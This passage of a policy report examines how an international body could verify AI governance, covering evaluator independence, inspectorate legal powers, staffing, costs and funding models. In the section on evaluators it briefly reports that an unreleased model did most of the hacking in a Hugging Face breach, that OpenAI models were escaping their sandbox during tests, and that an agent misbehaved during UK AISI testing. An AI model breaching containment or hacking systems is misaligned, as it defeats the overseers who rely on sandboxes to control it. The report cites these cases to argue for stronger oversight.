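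| Flags that are correct | 160 of 240 (67%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |

The system passes a test of equal error rates, because it catches the same share of fraud in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of honest people. It fails a test of whether a flag is equally reliable for both groups, because most flagged people in Group B are innocent. The arithmetic makes this unavoidable:

correct flags = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

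If a fraud-detection system catches the same share of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags the same share of honest claims in two groups, its flags will be less reliable for the group where fraud is rarer, unless it flags no honest claims.

To make the flags 67% reliable for Group B while still catching 80% of its fraud, the office would have to cut the group's wrongly flagged claims from 95 to 20. Honest people in Group A would then be nearly five times as likely to face an investigation as honest people in Group B. Better engineering could reduce the errors, but someone would still have to decide which kind of inequality is worse. That decision probably belongs to national lawmakers. An international body could check that they chose a measure before seeing the results and that the office met it.

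### Independent auditors and evaluators inside companies

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Auditors would test models and also examine records and decisions. Some proposals would go further by placing evaluators inside companies, with the employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised.

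The Hugging Face breach is a strong argument for having evaluators inside AI companies. An unreleased model did most of the hacking, so a test in the last weeks before release would have come too late. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's logs in late May might have noticed that models were escaping their sandbox and could have asked why the tests were continuing.

Companies can object that outsiders might leak their secrets, and evaluators have secrets of their own, including their test questions. Confidential computing could protect both sides in less sensitive tests, but it wouldn't help an auditor who needs to read emails or interview staff. A confidentiality agreement and legal penalties for leaks would be more useful in those cases. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods openly but withhold dangerous details, such as biological test questions.

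Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may soften a bad report to keep its access. SecureBio states that OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities but that SecureBio kept control of its methods, and readers have to take this on trust. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on all developers.

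It would still have to find people without ties to the industry, and those ties are common. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons committee chair asked the British government why Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding body, after accepting a senior lobbying role at Anthropic. The committee chair also asked whether some conflicts are too serious for an official to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions. Auditing a former employer should probably count as one of these, at least for a few years.

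Audits can also create false confidence. Customers who hear that independent experts tested a model may assume it is safe in every respect, even when the experts looked only at biology. Supporters of audits can reply that auditors should state clearly what they did not test, and that an imperfect audit is still better than a company's own assurances. SecureBio's discovery of the missing refusals supports their case. But if companies can decline audits, those that accept will mostly be the ones that expect to do well. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary self-regulation must be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

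Testing by outside evaluators also carries risks. UK AISI has acknowledged that an AI agent misbehaved during the institute's testing, so evaluators need containment rules at least as strict as those they expect of companies.

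## The authority, staff and money an AI verification body would need

A chip count, a model test and a review of a national regulator all require trained people, a legal right to do the work, and money that arrives on time. Existing organisations give a rough idea of the cost. The IAEA has €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, 39% of its operating budget, according to its *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The chemical weapons inspectorate budgeted €33.2 million for verification in 2026, out of €82.9 million in all (OPCW, 2025). The organisation that monitors nuclear tests has $139.31 million and more than 300 staff, according to CTBTO's *The Organization*.

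| Body | Money and people | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | €171.4 million (2026) | Over 3,000 checks at more than 1,300 sites (2024) |
| OPCW verification | €33.2 million (2026), about 100 inspectors | 210 industry inspections (2026 plan) |
| Test-ban organisation | $139.3 million (2026), over 300 staff | Data from a planned network of 337 facilities |
| Biological weapons support unit | Four staff | Meetings and members' reports, no inspections |
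| FATF | Five or six assessors per country, mostly on loan from governments | Each country about every six years |
| ICAO audit programme | ICAO staff plus auditors on loan from governments | 193 states, with continuous monitoring |
| OECD's Hiroshima scheme | A secretariat that checks forms, not content | 35 reports on the new questionnaire (to 30 November 2026) |
| UNESCO's readiness assessments | UNESCO staff plus a local team in each country | Nearly 60 countries in total (by 2025) |
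| UN AI Panel | 40 experts | A preliminary report and a brief on one incident (2026) |
| EU AI Office | 140 staff, 40 of them on AI safety | Information requests to leading developers (2026) |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year (2025) | Tests of new models, if developers agree |

Most of these figures aren't comparable. FATF and UNESCO look cheap partly because governments and local teams do much of the work, and the OECD's scheme looks cheap because companies write the reports and nobody tests them.

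Even the arms control bodies are hard to compare. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Dividing the IAEA's 2026 verification budget by that number gives about €12,000 per day, but the budget also pays for laboratories, cameras and analysts. The same calculation for the OPCW gives about €158,000 per industry inspection, which overstates the cost because its inspectors also check the destruction of chemical weapons.

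### Legal powers for each level of checking

| Activity | Authority it requires | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | An invitation, or a treaty or law if reporting is compulsory | The OECD's Hiroshima scheme |
| Questioning reports | A duty to answer by a deadline, with penalties for false answers | The European Commission's information requests |
| Entering sites | The state's consent in a treaty, and a national law that binds the owner | IAEA and OPCW inspections |
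| Testing models | A right to use the weights, computers and logs | The European Commission's model evaluations |
| Publishing findings | Members' consent in advance, or a rule that makes publication automatic | ICAO's safety scores |

A treaty normally binds governments, not companies, so inspectors need both a treaty and a national law to enter private sites. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law that lets officials get a search warrant if a company turns inspectors away. It also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty has no such exception. Similar exceptions could greatly weaken an AI treaty, so negotiators should read each member's draft law before relying on that member's promise.

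Export rules could also hinder model testing. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it. Members would have to exempt inspectors from such rules and protect them from lawsuits by companies that dislike their findings.

A body with no right of entry could still get others to do some checking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model. The company that rents out the chips confirms the notification before granting access to them. This would need a licensing law in each country but very few international staff. But some of the largest developers, including Google, own their data centres and would be confirming their own notifications.

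### Who inspects under 33 arms control treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguish between inspectors from the treaty's own parties, from a new organisation that the treaty creates, and from an existing organisation. Institutions supplied the inspectors for 47.4% of the mechanisms in treaties among many countries, but for only 4.9% in two-country treaties. (These percentages match 18 of 38 mechanisms and 3 of 61.)

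One reason to have a neutral secretariat is that it avoids the many separate arrangements countries would need to inspect each other. Two countries need two teams, but 40 would have to arrange 1,560 combinations of inspector and host. The accused will also find it harder to dismiss the secretariat's findings as politics.

Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that send back data, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors from rival parties. The Uppsala proposal for continuous monitoring, supported by visits, follows this pattern. But all ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, come from two-country treaties. A worldwide AI treaty that protected each state's own monitoring would therefore be new.

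The sample is small, and several mechanisms can come from the same treaty, so a few treaties may account for much of the pattern. The sample also shows which mechanisms negotiators chose, but not whether those mechanisms worked. Rival superpowers may have inspected each other because they trusted no one else, a reason that would still apply to the United States and China.

### Do enforcement provisions improve results?

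The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), in which Steven Hoffman, Prativa Baral and colleagues gathered 224 studies of treaties in many fields and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian issues, the sea and security mostly did not, and some had harmful side effects. In those fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to improve results.

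These studies support giving an AI treaty real penalties, but not very strongly. Governments choose which treaties to join, and may accept penalties more readily when they already plan to comply. Suppose 70% of governments that accept penalties would have complied anyway, compared with 40% of those that refuse. A treaty with penalties would then appear to raise compliance by 30 percentage points even if the penalties did nothing. Also, none of the studies covered a treaty on frontier AI.

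Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked through social pressure and changing norms more than through slow legal processes. If that applies to AI, a body that can publish a critical finding within weeks may achieve more than one that can refer a case to a court.

### Hiring people who could earn far more elsewhere

IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000–130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000–3 million, roughly four to 37 times as much. Many international officials pay no income tax on their salaries, which narrows the gap a little. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives than AI engineers.

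Most of an AI inspectorate's staff could be technicians who count chips and install power meters, accountants who compare purchase records, and lawyers who review a regulator's files. But it would also need engineers who can judge whether a test brought out a model's full ability, or whether a developer has disguised a training run as something else. A body that pays everyone on a standard civil service scale will probably struggle to hire those engineers.

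Limits on tenure make this harder. The OPCW lets most staff stay for only seven years, and the Uppsala researchers blame this rule for a brain drain. An inspectorate of 100 people with the same limit must replace at least 14 every year. If recruits need a year of training and spend their last year looking for another job, the organisation gets five fully productive years from each. Some turnover would help an AI verification body, since technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, but renewable contracts would allow it without forcing out the best people.

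Secondment, in which a government or company lends an employee and usually keeps paying the salary, is cheaper and would also bring in people with current experience. But these employees will return to their employers, so an engineer on loan from one developer could hardly inspect that developer, and might learn a rival's secrets while inspecting another.

Permanent staff can have conflicts of interest too. Suppose the body hires 40 model evaluators, eight from each of the five leading developers. If it bars them only from inspecting their former employer, 32 are available for each inspection. Also barring them from inspecting their former employer's competitors would prevent more conflicts in principle, but would leave nobody who had worked at a leading developer to inspect any of the five. A better compromise seems to be to ban evaluators from inspecting a former employer, make them declare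 their shareholdings publicly and require a waiting period before they return to industry.

Countries have conflicts of interest as well. The Lowy Institute commentary argues that a country with frontier laboratories might inspect them leniently or use inspections to spy on their rivals. It suggests that Australia, which has no such laboratories, could be a credible contributor, but concedes that China would trust an American ally less than the United States would.

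Security clearance may be the hardest problem to solve with money. Governments clear their own citizens, and the United States is unlikely to accept a Chinese clearance, or China an American one. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates partly get around this by letting states reject individual inspectors in advance, but states can abuse that right. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. An AI treaty could limit how many inspectors each state may reject.

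AI models could read logs and compare records, so the body would need fewer staff. But many of the best models come from the companies the body would inspect. The body would need to run these models on its own computers and check each company with a model from another developer.

### A secretariat for about $6 million

A body that only reviewed reports and national regulators would be cheap. Suppose 40 countries each agree to a review every four years, which means ten reviews a year. The secretariat has ten permanent managers and analysts, plus 14 people who work on the reviews. Each costs $165,000, of which $110,000 is pay and $55,000 covers pensions, insurance and similar costs.

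The 24 staff would cost $3.96 million. For each review, seven people would travel abroad at $8,000 each and translation would cost $60,000, which would add $1.16 million a year. Offices, computers and meetings would cost another $1.2 million, for a total of $6.3 million.

Five of the seven travellers are experts on loan from governments. If each spends eight weeks on a review, governments contribute about $1.4 million in staff time that won't appear in the budget. Reviewing each country every two years would double the review work but not the permanent staff, and would raise the secretariat's own costs to $9.8 million.

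### An inspectorate for 100 large data centres

An inspectorate costs far more. If it visited each of 100 data centres four times a year, with six inspectors staying five days, it would use 12,000 inspector-days, slightly fewer than the IAEA's total for 2023. If each inspector could spend 80 days a year on site, with the rest going to travel, training, reports and leave, the body would need 150 inspectors. It would also employ 150 support staff and 40 model evaluators, who would each earn $500,000.

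| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 300 inspectors and support staff at $165,000 | $49.5 million |
| 40 model evaluators at $555,000, including pensions and similar costs | $22.2 million |
| Travel at $6,000 per inspector per visit | $14.4 million |
| Cameras, meters and other equipment at $200,000 per site | $20.0 million |
| Secure offices and computers | $25.0 million |
| Total | $131.1 million |

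The equipment and office costs are guesses, but changing the other assumptions shows what drives the total.

| Change to the original plan | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|
| One visit a year instead of four | $83 million |
| Monthly visits | $259 million |
| Evaluators earn $110,000, like other staff | $116 million |
| Evaluators earn $3 million | $231 million |
| Everyone earns $500,000 | $248 million |
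| 300 data centres instead of 100 | $299 million |

Paying 40 specialists $500,000 each costs about $16 million more than paying them ordinary salaries, which is a small price for people who can recognise a disguised training run. Visits are the larger expense, because each extra one costs about $160,000, close to the rough OPCW figure, though the two figures cover different work. The number of sites matters just as much, and it would rise if more efficient training forced governments to lower their compute limit.

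Neither budget includes the development of verification hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that optimistic experts expected to reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimistic ones thought it was impossible. Harack and colleagues are closer to the optimists, but expect some agreements to need major investment in equipment.

If hardware cost $50 million to develop and allowed inspectors to visit once a year instead of four times, it would save $48 million a year and pay for itself in just over a year, not counting installation. Even with a one-in-five chance of success, the expected savings would cover the development cost in a little over five years. That is a good argument for funding the research, but not for signing a treaty that works only if the research succeeds. Governments could pay in stages and have rival engineers try to break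 each prototype before the next payment.

### Dues, gifts and fees

Most international inspectorates rely on assessed dues, which members are legally required to pay on a fixed scale, but many pay late or not in full. In June 2026, the IAEA's director general warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not paid, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). Unpaid contributions had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total due for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*.

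The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising the agency's reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) supports this. The reserve would then be about €37 million, less than a third of the unpaid contributions.

The OPCW is in worse trouble. By late November 2026, it was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). Its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that the organisation would pause operations in December to take stock. An AI inspectorate that depended on American and Chinese dues would let the two countries it most needed to inspect disrupt its work in the same way, by not paying, without having to block any inspections.

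Late payments can be almost as harmful as missing ones. The OPCW often can't use late money in the year it planned to, so the money later appears in its accounts as a "cash surplus", which came to €3.4 million for 2023. If the UN had a budget of $100 million but received and spent only $80 million, its rules required it to credit members with the other $20 million, which it had never received. The General Assembly changed this rule on 30 June 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026).

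That did not solve the underlying problem. The next day, the UN's finance chief said it had no cash beyond August, and only 119 of its 193 members had paid, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). In *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), financial controller Jose Navarro writes that the United States paid $827 million in September but still owed about $4.2 billion. The UN had abolished about 2,900 posts in January. Navarro accepts that the UN has duplicated work and could be leaner, but argues that nobody can judge its efficiency when its spending depends on whether members have paid.

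A budget can also shrink in real terms if it doesn't rise with prices. The IAEA's budget for 2026–2027 does not, and G-77 and China (2026), speaking for a large group of developing countries, called this another cut of 3.8% in the second year. If prices rise by 3.8% in each of two years, the same budget buys about 7% less. The OPCW has also frozen its budget, and it plans 31 fewer industry inspections in 2026 than it made before the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation urged the OPCW to restore them in 2027. The European Union has a similar worry about the upkeep of the nuclear test monitoring network.

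Voluntary contributions are quicker to arrange but easier to withdraw. For 2026, the IAEA listed €159.4 million of operational work that its regular budget did not cover, more than a quarter of the operational work in its plan. The OPCW's mission in Syria also relies mainly on voluntary contributions. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Voluntary contributions suit a pilot project or a new laboratory, but a verification body shouldn't depend on them for salaries, because it has to inspect its donors.

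The parties under inspection could pay instead. States that have chemical weapons must already reimburse the OPCW for some inspections, though the OPCW expected only about €248,000 from this in 2026, or 0.3% of its budget. Fees raise much more for the European Medicines Agency, which gets about nine-tenths of its income from them. The EU also charges very large online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to supervise them. But a charge on profits like this would raise nothing from an AI developer that was losing money.

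Charging by the chip would avoid this. If the 100 data centres held 50,000 chips each, a yearly fee of about $26 per chip would pay for the $131 million inspectorate. Income would rise with the number of chips to inspect. Companies might expect leniency in return for their money, so governments should collect the fee by law and pass it on. The inspectorate should have no say in which companies pay. A government could still withhold what it collected, but a reserve of six months' spending, about $66 million, would at least give other members time to respond.

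### A new body or an existing one?

An existing organisation has offices, a payroll, legal immunity for its staff, and years of experience negotiating access. Diplomats who met in New York in February 2026 warned strongly against duplicating existing forums, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). They were discussing the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, but the same concern applies to a new inspectorate. They also warned against mandate drift, in which an organisation gradually takes on work beyond its original purpose, and this is a reason against giving nuclear inspectors the job of verifying AI.

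There are also large legal obstacles to having the IAEA verify AI. Its statute covers nuclear energy, and amending it requires a two-thirds vote and then acceptance by two-thirds of the members, now 120 of 180. In 1999, members approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's board, but a quarter of a century later too few had accepted it for it to take effect. The agency can barely pay for its current inspections, so it can't afford to learn a new field.

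Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not favour giving the IAEA this work either. They want a new inspectorate because they think inspections between pairs of countries will not be enough for a global technology, which is probably true for a treaty that limits training runs. But a new organisation would still face late payments, since many of the same governments would fund it. It would also take years to create, while AI capabilities change every few months.

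A review secretariat doesn't have to wait for that. An existing organisation could host it under a separate board and budget, much as the OECD houses FATF's secretariat in Paris. National offices could supply some of the expertise. The Lowy Institute commentary notes that Australia has a safeguards office experienced in nuclear and chemical verification, and an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million over four years, but nothing that connects the two. It proposes a joint research programme, open to universities and data-centre operators.

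If governments later wanted an inspectorate, they could set up a preparatory commission to hire staff, test equipment and practise inspections in volunteers' data centres before a treaty took effect. The nuclear test-ban organisation has worked under such a commission since 1996.
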